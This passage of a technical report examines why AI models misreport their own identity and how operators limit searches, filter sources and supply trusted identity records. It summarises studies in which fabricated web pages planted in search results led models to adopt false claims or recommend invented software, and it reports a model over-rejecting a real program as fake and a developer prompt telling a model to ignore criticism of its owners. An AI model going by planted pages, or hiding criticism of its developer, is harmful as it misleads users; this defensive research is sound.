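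4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted by recognizing that the fabricated pages might be coordinated and relying on the remaining results, which works only if there are other results to rely on.

This argument is weaker for the best-known models. When Anthropic or OpenAI releases a model, its announcement and many news reports appear within hours, so a fabricated page has to compete with them. A small developer's model might have only one announcement and a few forum posts. Even a famous model is vulnerable on narrow questions its announcement doesn't cover, such as whether it has a surname. Attackers also need a motive. A false claim about a chatbot's surname may offer only amusement, but promoting a product or lying about where to buy access to the model can earn money.

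Greater suspicion helps only partly, because it can also lead a model to reject things that are real. Chen and colleagues asked two of the most resistant models about installing add-ons for OpenClaw, a real program for running AI agents. With unaltered search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in eight of ten cases. When the results contained three fabricated pages promoting an invented add-on, it refused every time, while GPT-5.4-mini gave the command to install it in all ten cases. A model as suspicious as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in this test might reject accurate pages about its own latest version, especially if its training data ends before the release. GPT-5 made a similar mistake without searching when it reasoned that GPT-5 was not out yet.

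A security prompt with instructions to examine and compare sources reduced the rate of successful attacks from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

### From outside facts to facts about the model

These experiments apply most directly to product facts such as prices, limits and release dates. A model can learn an old price in training just as it can learn the name of a former chancellor, and a search for either may return a current, outdated or false answer. Following the retrieved text is often the right choice, because a chatbot that always relied on what it learned in training would avoid some false claims but keep quoting prices from before its release.

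A model's weights may not contain its version number. Models adopted retrieved claims more often when they were less likely to know the fact, which suggests that they would readily accept a version number they retrieved. Yang and colleagues counted an error when a model accepted a false statement, but a page headed "Claude Opus 5" can be true in every detail and still mislead Opus 5.5. A model that has learned to detect false pages would have no reason to reject it.

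A model may hold beliefs about its own family and character more strongly than the outside facts in these studies, because a developer can train those beliefs directly with many examples. That could explain why Variengien's models barely changed their views of themselves, and why Claude Opus 5.5 rejected The Stochastic Parrot's false record. Neither test measured how strongly the models held those beliefs beforehand. GPT-6 Sol accepted the same false record, so training a model's identity does not always make it resistant to such claims.

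A strongly held belief about identity can also be wrong. If a Kimi model that calls itself Claude behaved as Nemotron did with its earlier answers, it could retrieve an accurate page about Kimi and still keep the wrong name. Training models to accept outside claims about themselves less readily would protect a correct name but also make a wrong one harder to fix.

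## Limiting searches and sources for questions about the self

Models readily adopt what they retrieve, so an operator may do better to keep misleading pages away from them, either by stopping a model from searching for information about itself or by controlling which pages a search returns. xAI tried to do both through Grok 4's prompt in July 2025, after the model had called itself "Hitler" and had looked up Elon Musk's opinions when asked for its own.

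### What xAI changed

xAI edited two prompt files, and Willison reproduced both changes. The edit that dealt with the surname applies when a question concerns Grok's own "identity, behavior, or preferences". It gives the model three instructions:

- Do not trust third-party sources on the web or X.
- Present the identity you already know, "even if search results are about Grok".
- Avoid searching the web or X.

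If Grok follows the instruction not to search, it won't retrieve the misleading page. The warning about third-party sources matters when such a page reaches Grok another way, for example if the user pastes it into the chat. The instruction to keep a known identity goes further than entity linking because it tells Grok to disregard even pages that are about Grok. The surname case required this because the meme was about xAI's chatbot, not a namesake.

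xAI later added the words "even when asked" to the instruction not to search. Without them, a user could get around the rule by typing "search the web for your surname". With them, a user who has a good reason to want a search can't have one.

The other edit added a line to the main system prompt requiring Grok's answers to come from its own analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok". The line targets stand-in errors, and the mention of past Grok also covers version errors about opinions. It limits what Grok may rely on but does not forbid the search. Two days before Willison's post, The Decoder had found a comment by xAI in the prompt saying that taking preferences from its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI".

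It is unclear how much of this wording still applies. xAI published its prompts in a repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found prompts there in November 2025 for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and the version other companies use through the API. xAI's GitHub page from late 2025 dates the last update to 2 September. In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products, which suggests that xAI's repository had lapsed by then.

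An unofficial documentation page, *Grok 4.2*, reproduces part of a later prompt. The prompt still requires independent analysis, but the rest of the rule now applies only when a user asks for a personal opinion on a contentious political topic that does not require a search. In those cases, Grok must not rely on the beliefs of Musk, xAI or past Grok, and now must not search for them either. The published part contains no instruction about Grok's identity, but xAI may have kept one elsewhere in the prompt.

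Even an up-to-date repository may not match the prompt that is running. Willison noticed that one of the instructions xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts of July 2025 did not appear in the history of its published prompts. xAI was copying prompts to the repository by hand, and he urged it to automate this.

### Recognizing a question about the model

Query suppression means preventing a model from searching when a question is about the model itself. The system first has to recognize such a question. A program could look for the word "you" in the user's message or for the model's name in the model's search query. The table shows both rules applied to invented questions for Grok.

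| User's question | Model's query | Rule: block if the question contains "you" or "your" | Rule: block if the query contains "Grok" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is your surname? | Grok surname | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Who do you support in this conflict? | Elon Musk stance on conflict | Blocks it | Misses it |
| What does the chatbot on this site cost? | Grok price | Misses it | Blocks it |
| Can you find me a hotel in Rome? | hotels in Rome | False alarm | Allows it |
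| What did reporters write about Grok's posts in July 2025? | Grok posts July 2025 news | Allows it | False alarm |

The question about the chatbot on this site describes the model without naming it, so a rule that checks only the user's words may not identify it as a question about the model. Checking only the search query can also fail. In the Musk example, once the model replaces "you" with "Elon Musk", nothing in the query indicates that the question was about Grok.

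A language model would classify these questions better than a word search because it can distinguish requests like "can you find me a hotel" from questions about the chatbot. The question about reporters is harder to classify because it concerns Grok's behavior, so xAI's instruction seems to cover it. If so, a user researching the news would get no search, even though third-party sources are the only possible evidence of what journalists wrote. A better rule would depend on whether the user wants a self-report or an account of what other people have published.

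False alarms can also outnumber correct blocks when few questions are about the model. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 questions, 100 are about the model. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would block 95 self-searches and 198 ordinary ones, so about two-thirds of its blocks would be mistakes. The same thing can happen with any classifier that looks for something rare. An operator can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but more self-searches will then get through.

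### Instructions and enforced limits

xAI's rule was an instruction in the prompt, and Grok could still search if it failed to follow it. An operator can instead set a limit in the software that runs the search. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for developers, describes both kinds of control. Claude decides when to search, and the operator can use the system prompt to make it search more or less readily. To enforce a limit, the operator sets a maximum number of searches per turn. A customer's administrator can also turn web search off for the whole organization.

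According to the documentation, Claude's reasons to search include explicit requests and questions about current prices or product information that may have changed. Claude would therefore normally search when asked about its own price, and an operator who wants to prevent that has to override the normal behavior.

Instructions may be a weak way to limit searches and sources, since advising models to compare search results with their own knowledge helped only a little in Yang and colleagues' experiment. An instruction not to search may be easier to follow, because the model only has to avoid calling the tool, but the experiment did not test one.

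A maximum number of searches has a different weakness, which is that it applies to every subject. An operator who wants to block self-searches alone has to add a check, and there are two places to put it:

1. Before the request, the operator's software can classify the user's message. If the message is about the model, the software sends it without the search tool, and nothing the user types can make the model search.
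2. At the search tool, the software can classify each query and refuse those about the model. This also covers a self-search that an agent begins in the middle of a longer task.

Checking each query requires control over the search tool. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, Anthropic's systems run its web search, and the customer's software sees the query and results only afterwards. A company using this tool can check messages before sending them, but it would need its own search tool to check each query before it runs.

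When the software refuses a search, it should tell the model why. If it returns an empty list instead, the model may conclude that no page exists and tell the user, for example, that its developer has published no price. Anthropic's tool returns an error code when Claude tries to exceed the maximum number of searches, so Claude at least has evidence that the search failed.

### What the model can no longer find out

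A model that can't search for information about itself has only its weights and the operator's prompt to draw on. Developers change prices and set retirement dates after training, so the model may give an old price or fail to warn a customer that it will soon be retired.

Even the developer's name can change. Banks (2026), in the newsletter The Signal, describes Grok's developer as SpaceXAI, a SpaceX subsidiary formerly called xAI. By November 2026 the company was called SpaceXSI, according to Dent (2026) in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*. A Grok model that follows the instruction to trust its own knowledge could name xAI as its developer long after that name went out of use.

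Dent's article also shows how limiting searches can keep a model from learning about its own faults. A flaw in Grok Build, the company's coding agent, let sensitive data leak from thousands of users, including SpaceXSI itself. Someone who asks Grok Build "Have you leaked anyone's files?" is asking about its behavior. If the agent can't search, it answers from training data that probably ends before the leak, and may wrongly reassure the user.

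Suppressing searches does little harm when no web page can answer the question, such as what Grok's surname is or which version of a model is running. There is therefore a good case for suppression on questions about names, versions and personal opinions, but a poor one on questions about prices, retirement dates and reported faults. If a model has the wrong name for itself, suppression makes little difference, because neither a search for that name nor a ban on searching will correct it.

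### Restricting the domains

An operator can restrict where search results come from instead of banning the search. An allowed list limits results to certain websites, while a blocked list excludes certain websites. Anthropic accepts either kind of list in a request but not both. An entry for a company's main domain also covers its subdomains, such as a documentation site, but an entry for a subdomain covers only that subdomain.

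A search entry can also include a path, so an operator could limit results to the pricing section of a site. Anthropic's web fetch tool, which retrieves a whole page from a given address, compares only the domain, so an entry with a path never matches. If an operator copied a list of such entries from the search tool to the fetch tool, they would neither permit nor block any pages.

A list of allowed domains can easily leave out an official source by accident. Anthropic publishes its company news on one domain and its developer documentation on another, so a list with only the company's domain would exclude the documentation with the prices. Older software may not support such lists. OpenAI offers domain filters in its current web search tool but not in the earlier preview version, which it still maintains.

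Enforcement can also fail. A developer reports in *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests with GPT-5.4-mini, or about 6%. This is one developer's count, and a site's presence among the sources does not prove that it influenced the answer. Even if blocking worked perfectly, it would be a poor defense against false self-reports, because the operator would have to predict which sites will publish false claims about its model.

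For searches of X, OpenRouter's documentation describes settings that allow or exclude particular accounts instead of domains. Excluding Musk's account would have blocked the X search in Willison's test of Grok 4, but not the web search for Musk's stance that the model ran first.

Limiting a search to the developer's own sites would remove most jokes, rumors and planted pages. It would help much less with version errors, because developers document their releases side by side. Anthropic's release notes, for example, list the prices of Claude Fable 5.2 and 5.1 together. Stand-in errors might increase, since a model that searched official pages for its own opinions would find almost only the company's.

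Official pages can also mention namesakes. To show developers what a search result looks like, Anthropic's documentation uses a query for the birth date of Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory. A Claude model that searched only Anthropic's documentation for "Claude born" could find Shannon's birth date and birthplace, 30 April 1916 in Petoskey, Michigan. A current model would be unlikely to accept that date as its own, but limiting a search to a trusted domain does not guarantee results about the right Claude.

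### How well filtering works

An operator who doesn't want to limit a search to official sites needs another way to separate good pages from bad ones. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026; first version 2025) measured how unreliable pages affect search agents and compared two defenses.

Of 8,933 highly ranked Google results for realistic queries, an AI judge classified 4.3% as probable content farms, sites that publish low-value articles to attract search traffic. In the same study, a small model, Qwen3-8B, answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions about health with and without search. Search changed the answer in 46 cases, mostly towards accepting a risky treatment.

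The main experiment has 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful advice, hidden instructions and misinformation. Each case pairs a harmless question with one unreliable page written by an AI model. The researchers added this page after the real search results, usually five, and checked whether the agent's answer showed the intended harm. They tested 17 models in three arrangements. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini, which had the highest rate in the study.

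| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Software searches for the user's exact words and inserts the results | 90.5% |
| The model can call a search tool up to three times | 77.8% |
| A research system splits the question up and searches in rounds | 57.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a search tool was misled in only 4.6% of cases. Dong and colleagues ran these tests between September and November 2025, so the models they tested are old. Attacks succeeded less often on average in Chen and colleagues' more recent test, but that test used different pages and counted only product recommendations, so comparing the two results doesn't show whether models have improved.

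One defense, a reminder in the prompt that some websites might be unreliable, had little effect. In the other, a separate copy of GPT-4.1-mini examined the results and removed suspicious pages before the agent saw them. This filter caught 44.2% of the unreliable pages and cut successful attacks by roughly half, which is consistent with the remaining pages misleading the agent as often as before. Most of the pages it caught had been made with little effort to look trustworthy, so a careful forger would probably get more pages past it.

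GPT-4.1-mini could therefore identify many bad pages when asked only to judge them, yet it treated such pages as reliable when answering the user. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge-action gap. This gap is a good reason to check pages in a separate step, and it casts doubt on xAI's approach of instructing the answering model to distrust third-party sources.

More searching also helped. When GPT-4.1-mini could choose how often to search, up to a maximum of three times, 74.6% of attacks succeeded. When the researchers forced it to search three times, the rate fell to 49.9%, and with nine forced searches it fell to 36.7%. For ordinary questions, then, more searching was better protection than query suppression, because later searches could bring in accurate pages. This benefit depends on accurate pages existing. Repeated searches for Grok's surname would keep finding the same meme, and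 repeated searches for a day-old model could keep returning pages about its predecessor.

### Ranking and checking pages

A search system can also give every page a reliability score and multiply it by the page's relevance score. In an invented example, a forum joke about a model's shutdown has a relevance of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.2, which gives 0.18. The developer's announcement has a relevance of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.9, which gives 0.54, so it ranks above the joke.

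Changing the order is not enough if the model reads both pages. In line with Chen and colleagues' results, Dong and colleagues found that moving the unreliable page did not greatly affect GPT-4.1-mini, although the page did the most harm when it came first. Ranking is useful mainly when the system discards everything below a certain score. Discarding pages is also risky, because attacks in Dong and colleagues' tests succeeded more often when the agent received fewer results. If a false page is kept, there are fewer accurate pages to offset it.

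Reliability scores rate a website or a page, but a model can still misread a page that deserves its high score. Bing took the false claim about Bard's closure from a technology news article that called the claim a mistake. Any reasonable reliability ranking would have kept that article.

A different filter selects pages by subject. Before the answering model reads anything, a separate program compares the title, extract and date of each result with the exact name of the release. It passes on pages about that release, rejects pages about another model and marks the rest as undecided, which applies the entity linker's no-match decision to filtering. In newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude already writes and runs code that filters the results before they enter its input. Anthropic designed this to remove irrelevant text and save tokens, but the code could also keep only the passages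 that contain "Fable 5.2".

Such a simple test would drop a useful announcement that refers only to "our new model" and keep a passage that names Fable 5.2 but gives the price of 5.1. Dates can also be misleading, because the tool reports when a site was last updated. A review of an older release can look new if someone fixed a typo in it yesterday.

The table lists the errors each method could prevent if it worked as intended. The entries are judgments based on how the methods work.

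| Method | Namesake | Version | Stand-in | False-claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress self-searches | Yes | If the weights are up to date | If the model does not know its owner's views | If the claim is not in the weights |
| Forbid reliance on the developer's views, as xAI did | No | For opinions of past versions | Yes | No |
| Allow only official domains | Mostly | No | No | Most jokes and planted pages |
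| Discard pages from unreliable sites | No | No | No | Some |
| Check which entity each page describes | Yes | If the page names the release | If the program compares the page with the model, not the query | No |

No row covers all four errors, but an allowed list and an entity check work well together. The list removes jokes about the right model, which an entity check would accept, and the check removes official pages about the wrong release. Stand-in errors still need a separate rule.

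### When the developer chooses the sources

A developer that decides what its model may read about itself can also hide criticism. In February 2025, users found an instruction in the system prompt of xAI's Grok to ignore sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation (Fortune, 2025). Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's chief engineer, said that the company removed the instruction as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk had not been involved. The instruction protected two people, but a developer could use the same method to protect its model.

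xAI's later rule about identity comes close to doing so. It covers Grok's behavior as well as its name, and it tells the model that third-party sources on the subject can't be trusted. Read literally, it would lead Grok to disbelieve news reports about its own antisemitic posts. Nothing suggests that xAI wrote the rule for this purpose, since the company was responding to a false surname. But the wording that keeps out the meme also keeps out the journalism.

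Different questions need different sources. A developer decides what its model is called, what it costs and when it will retire, so its own announcement is the best evidence on these points, and a user loses little if the model reads nothing else. If the question is whether the model is biased, leaks data or performs better than a competitor's, the search should include independent reporting and tests alongside the developer's statement, because the developer does not decide the answer and has an interest in a favorable one. For both kinds of question, it is useful to check that a source describes the right model, because criticism of Fable 5.1 may not apply to 5.2.

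Some questions need both official and independent sources. "How long do you keep my messages?" asks about a policy that the developer wrote, but only outsiders are likely to report that the developer has broken it. "Is Fable 5.2 worth the money?" needs the official price and an independent assessment. A system that sorts questions by the sources they need will make mistakes, some more serious than others. If it treats a price question as a request for an assessment, the model may find an outdated price on a blog, but a citation lets the user check it. If it treats a question about a data leak as a question of identity, the user may never learn that the leak happened. The system should therefore search more widely when it is unsure.

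Users also need to see the restriction. They caught the instruction about Musk and Trump because xAI let them read the prompt, and Babuschkin cited this as a reason to keep prompts open. In November 2025, only two of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute reviewed, Anthropic and xAI, published system prompts for their leading models. A domain list is harder to notice than an instruction because it is set in the search tool and need not appear in the prompt. Citations show users which sites an answer came from, but not which sites the operator excluded. A developer that limits what its model can read about itself could answer much of the objection by publishing the list.

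## Giving the model a trusted record of its identity

A trusted record is a statement of a model's identity and product facts that the developer or operator maintains and supplies to the model. The model can use this record to identify its own release. A list of approved websites can keep a false page away from the model, but it cannot establish which release the model is.

### From "I" to an identifier

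The operator's software has to include an identifier such as `claude-opus-5` in every request to specify which model it is calling. It can also copy that identifier into the text it sends to the model. Because only that model receives the text, the model can learn from it which name is its own, which it can't learn from a web page. The record also has to arrive through a channel that outsiders can't write to. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 advises caution about tagged text in a user's message, even when that text is labeled as coming from Anthropic.

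The record should name the exact release. *The Situated Identity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) proves a limit on how well an agent can answer questions about itself from a vaguer description. It gives the example of two software engineers called Mara who have the same age, home state and hobbies, but only one of whom has lived in Kyoto. An agent that has only the shared profile cannot know which Mara it is supposed to be. If m life histories fit one profile, the agent's answers to questions that distinguish them can be valid at most 1/m of the time on average.

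The same reasoning applies to versions. Suppose a record contains only "You are Claude Fable", and the operator sends it to both Fable 5.1, which costs $10 per million input tokens, and Fable 5.2, which costs $8. If the model answers "$8" with probability p, it is right with probability p when it is Fable 5.2 and at most 1 − p when it is Fable 5.1:

average accuracy ≤ (p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 1/2

This assumes that the model's only information about its identity is the record. The two releases could do better if each had learned its version in training. Adding the version to the record removes the limit.

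He and Yu also ran a small pilot with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, using two pairs of invented lives. The models scored 0% at telling the lives apart when they had only the profile, and 87.5% to 100% when they had the recorded histories.

### Forms of the record

The simplest trusted record is an identity line in the system prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), a translated documentation page, contains the line "This iteration of Claude is Claude Opus 4.7", the identifier `claude-opus-4-7` and a knowledge cutoff of the end of January 2026. The cutoff alone would not identify the model, since Anthropic's prompts for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 give the same cutoff. Other developers seem to use identity lines too. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* reports that the web interfaces of the models in its main studies all appeared to have similar text in their instructions.

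A prompt can also direct the model to developer documentation. The Opus 5 prompt gives the address of the pages on Claude Tag, a version of Claude for the workplace chat program Slack, and tells the model it can search them. The same prompt tells Claude to respond to questions about prices and message limits by saying it doesn't know and sending the user to Anthropic's support site. Anthropic uses its published prompts in some chats with web search turned off, where a model could not search the Claude Tag pages. Documentation covers many releases, so it is useful only after another source has identified which release the model is.

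A model card, or system card, is a developer's report on a model and its pre-release testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 that is not more capable overall than Fable 5. Such statements help distinguish closely related models, but even an official card can contain the wrong model name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and two days later the company corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

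The serving software also returns metadata, or information about the reply, along with the text. In the forum post *Why are LLMs misidentifying themselves?*, a developer using the programming toolkit LangChain compared the identifiers in this metadata with the names three models gave for themselves.

| Identifier requested | Identifier in the metadata | Name the model gave |
|---|---|---|
| `claude-haiku-4-5` | `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
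| `grok-4` | `grok-4-0709` | Grok-1.5 |
| `gemini-2.5-pro` | `gemini-2.5-pro` | Gemini 1.0 Pro |

The right name was in the developer's program each time, but the model never received it. Metadata becomes a trusted record only if the software copies it into the model's input. The metadata arrives with the reply, so for that reply the software has to use the identifier from the request or from an earlier reply. The metadata can be more exact than the identifier in the request. For Haiku and Grok, it replaced a general name with a dated version of the model.

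### A resolution order

These forms suit different questions, so a model needs a rule for which to use. The following order combines them:

1. Read the exact identifier from the record. If the record has none, do not take one from the web.
2. If the question is about a stable fact, such as the version or the knowledge cutoff, answer from the record.
3. If the fact can change, search official pages for the identifier and use only passages about that release.
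4. If there is still no answer, say "I have none" when the record is known to be complete on that point, and "I don't know" otherwise.

The distinction in step 4 comes from He and Yu's rule for invented biographies. If a biography's author says its list of household pets for 2021 is complete, and the list contains no dog, the agent may say it had no dog that year. But if the biography doesn't mention breakfast, the agent can't conclude that it never ate cereal. He and Yu call this restraint "appropriate ignorance".

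Suppose someone asks Grok 4 for its surname. The record identifies the model as Grok 4, which completes step 1. If xAI has added that the model has no other names, the model answers "I have no surname" at step 2. A surname is not a changing product fact, so the model does not search and never finds the meme. If the record does not mention other names, the model answers "I don't know of one" at step 4, which is less informative but harmless.

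A question about a retirement date needs a search. Suppose that someone asks Claude Opus 5 when Anthropic will retire it. The record supplies `claude-opus-5`, but even a date in the record could be out of date, so the model searches Anthropic's documentation for the identifier. The match has to be exact, to exclude `claude-opus-5-5`. What it should say depends on what it finds:

- If an official page gives a date for Opus 5, the model reports the date and links to the page.
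- If an official list covers every model and shows no date for Opus 5, the model says that Anthropic has announced none.
- If the search finds no such page, the model says it doesn't know and directs the user to Anthropic.

Official pages that use identifiers make step 3 easier. Anthropic's release notes, for example, list `claude-fable-5-2` with its price and its limit of 128,000 output tokens. The model still has to check which release each figure belongs to.

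### Retrieving identity from a store

An operator can also keep the record in a database and have the software retrieve parts of it when needed. In *ID-RAG*, Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated people. They stored each person's beliefs, values and traits as a knowledge graph, a set of linked facts such as "Alice, is politically, Conservative". Before each action, a language model decided which kinds of facts would be relevant, and the software retrieved them, turned them into sentences and added them to the agent's input.

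Platnick and colleagues simulated a mayoral election with five agents. The two candidates, Alice and Bob, had handwritten graphs with 17 and 16 items. The researchers compared three arrangements. In the baseline, an agent worked out its identity from a general memory of events. In the other two, it received either the retrieved facts or the whole graph. Each simulation covered seven hours of election day, and the researchers averaged four runs per arrangement.

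Each candidate answered 20 questions about its identity, and its recall score measured how close its answers were in meaning to the correct ones. With GPT-4o mini, retrieval raised the score in the final hour from 0.51 to 0.58 for Alice and from 0.52 to 0.60 for Bob. The agents with retrieval could consult their graphs during the quiz, so part of the gain may come from looking up the answers.

Retrieval also shortened the simulations, apparently because the agents had fewer repetitive conversations.

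| Model | Time saved with retrieved facts | Time saved with the whole graph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 22% |

The stronger model did better with everything in its input, while the weaker one did better with a selection. A deployed model's identity takes a few lines, so an operator can send all of it every time. Retrieval would add a step that could miss the one fact the model needs. Retrieval makes more sense for a long list of product facts.

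The experiment provides little evidence about whether a record makes a real model's self-reports true. Alice is a conservative because the researchers wrote that she is, so an agent that repeats her graph is right by definition. A deployed model's version doesn't depend on its record, so a model that repeats its record could be wrong. Alice's persona also didn't conflict with an identity the model had already learned, whereas a Kimi model that has learned to call itself Claude would have to override that name.

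### When the software stops sending the record

A record helps only while it is in the model's input. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated a case in which the software sent the record only once. Paul was a personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 through the agent program OpenClaw, which regularly sent it automated "heartbeat" messages telling it to check for tasks. In February 2026, after several heartbeats, the agent answered a greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. It also said it could not send messages on the chat service Discord, although the user was reading its reply there.

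The failure occurred because the software sent the persona with the command that started a session but not with the commands that resumed it. In one two-turn test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478, while the conversation history remained intact. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that repeated heartbeats had displaced the persona, but the failure did not occur in any of 46 tests that kept the persona in the system prompt, including a word-for-word replay of the incident.

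The main experiment reproduced this fault in 40 sessions and sent the persona again on every turn in another 20. Each session had 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats, followed by the greeting from the original incident. A session failed if the agent treated Paul as someone else, did not recognize that the user was talking to it on Discord, or included the heartbeat's code word in its reply. Of the 40 sessions with the fault, 37 failed. None of the other 20 did. The number of heartbeats made little difference, since all ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed.

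Follow-up tests changed one part of the arrangement at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A conversation with a person replaced the heartbeats, without the persona | 0 of 20 agents treated Paul as someone else |
| The software restored the persona before the greeting | 10 of 10 agents recovered |
| The greeting left out the name "Paul", without the persona | 0 of 10 treated Paul as someone else, but all 10 said they were Claude when asked |

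Conversation history could therefore sustain the persona for a while, but a single automated message ended it. The last row is a warning to operators that an agent can chat normally after losing its assigned identity.

Telling the agent that it was wrong did not reliably fix the problem. In the original incident, the agent went back to normal after the user pointed out that they were reading its messages on Discord. The same correction restored normal conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions. When Fraile Navarro then asked agents that seemed to have recovered who was speaking, only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents whose persona the software had kept sending. These counts use categories that Fraile Navarro revised after coders disagreed; the original categories gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.

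These agents were right about the underlying model when they said "I'm Claude", so they had lost the operator's persona without adopting a false identity. Losing the line that states the model's version could do more damage, because a model's weights are a less reliable source for its version than for its family. A model that resumes a session without that line may start giving a predecessor's version as its own, and then search for information about that version.

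OpenClaw now resends the identity on every turn by default, though the old behavior remains an option. Fraile Navarro also cites reports of lost system prompts in two other agent programs, Claude Code and pi. The experiments covered only one model and one software setup, so the failure rate elsewhere could be very different.

### Records that are out of date or describe something else

A record in the model's input can still be wrong. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.7 described it as "the most advanced and intelligent model". By 30 October, the prompt described the same model as coming from an earlier generation. In Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), another translated page, the 28 May prompt described Opus 4.8 as the newest Claude model. That was out of date twelve days later, when Anthropic released Fable 5. The prompt for Fable 5, in Anthropic's *Системные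 подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), described it as the company's most advanced generally available model.

The names and identifiers in these prompts remained correct, and only the comparisons with other models went out of date. A developer can avoid much of this problem by recording a release date instead of the word "newest", and by telling the model when to look for updates. The Opus 5 prompt does the latter for one topic. It includes a notice that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored access on 1 July. It adds that the notice is Claude's only source for this and that Claude should check for newer information when it can search.

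Redirected questions create another mismatch. When Anthropic's safeguards pass a question from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5, the prompt still calls Opus 5 the "currently selected version". This correctly identifies the model that is answering, but the user selected Fable 5.2. Anthropic adds a separate passage to tell Opus 5 about the redirection, which Anthropic says happens in under 5% of sessions on average.

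An application built by another company may leave out the identity line. The model may still give an exact identifier, because it can learn a published identifier from its training text as easily as it learns a name. An exact identifier is therefore evidence of the model's identity only if it came from the record. In the forum thread on Google's coding tool Antigravity, *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, the user argued that the model must have received wrong metadata because it gave a full identifier, `claude-sonnet-4-20250514`, but the model could have learned that identifier in training.

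A participant who tried the same question in Antigravity got the answer "I'm Antigravity." This is reasonable if "you" means the coding tool, but it doesn't tell the user which model is running. A model that searched for its own price under that name would also find the tool's subscription price instead of the model's API price. A record can avoid this confusion by listing the application and the model separately. In Fraile Navarro's experiment, all 17 agents that kept their Paul persona also named or described the underlying model.

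### Resellers and mismatched models

The record's author may also be wrong about the model, or lying. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without disclosing where they send customers' requests. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested eight models at each of three services.

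Zhang and colleagues used a fingerprinting program, which sends a model a set of chosen questions and compares its replies with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the best match was a different model from the one advertised. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model from Zhipu AI. But in seven of the 11 cases, the match was another model from the same developer, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash. A customer would be unlikely to notice such a difference from the model's general manner.

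A fingerprint match is evidence of substitution but not proof. When the researchers tested the program on services whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that software-only methods are unreliable and miss subtle substitutions. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that a provider's system prompt can change a model's text enough to make an honest service look dishonest.

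The 45.83% figure is also a poor estimate for the whole market, because it comes from three services that the researchers chose partly for their popularity. *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026), a study by the vendor BazaarLink, found some sign of substitution in 10 of 171 services and repeated signs in 2 of 149. *Forty Questions* also found very little substitution. The risk seems to depend heavily on where a customer buys access.

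An identity line can hide the fact that a reseller has substituted a different model. APIYI, a reseller, advises customers whose models give the wrong name to add a system message stating the right one. This advice is sensible if the reseller is honest, and APIYI says that it forwards requests to the official services. But a substituted model would probably repeat the same line. APIYI also points customers to the model identifier in each reply's metadata, which a dishonest reseller could change. If the record is false, the resolution order fails at step 1, and the model searches official pages for the wrong identifier and gives accurate facts about a model that is not running.

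Better evidence has to come from someone other than the reseller. Zhang and colleagues recommend buying access directly from the developer where possible. Otherwise, they advise customers to test a service before relying on it and repeat the tests during use, because a reseller can switch models at any time. They also suggest that developers offer a way to verify a model's identity independently.

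### Names, abilities and behavior

A trusted record can settle a model's name because the developer chooses the name, but a record that says the model is good at chemistry or rarely lies could still be wrong. The record can include test results on such questions, but these are only evidence, and a user may have reason to doubt them.

A model's abilities also depend on how a provider runs it. Zhang and colleagues found that the fingerprints of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the advertised model at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google's own service. They suggest that the resellers may have reduced how much the model reasoned before answering. A record that named the model correctly and quoted Google's score would have misled the resellers' customers.

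Effort settings can complicate a developer's own results too. Anthropic originally wrote in its card for Fable 5 that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at the "max" setting, but later changed this to "high". A record that includes a score should therefore include the test's date and settings.

Some of a model's abilities depend on the tools available in a particular conversation. A developer can't list these in a fixed record, because each user connects different services. The April prompt for Opus 4.7 told Claude to search its list of tools before saying that it couldn't see a user's calendar, location or files. If a user asks "Can you run this program?", trying to run it gives better evidence than any description. But the models in Variengien's experiment mostly kept their old views of themselves even when they could run such tests.

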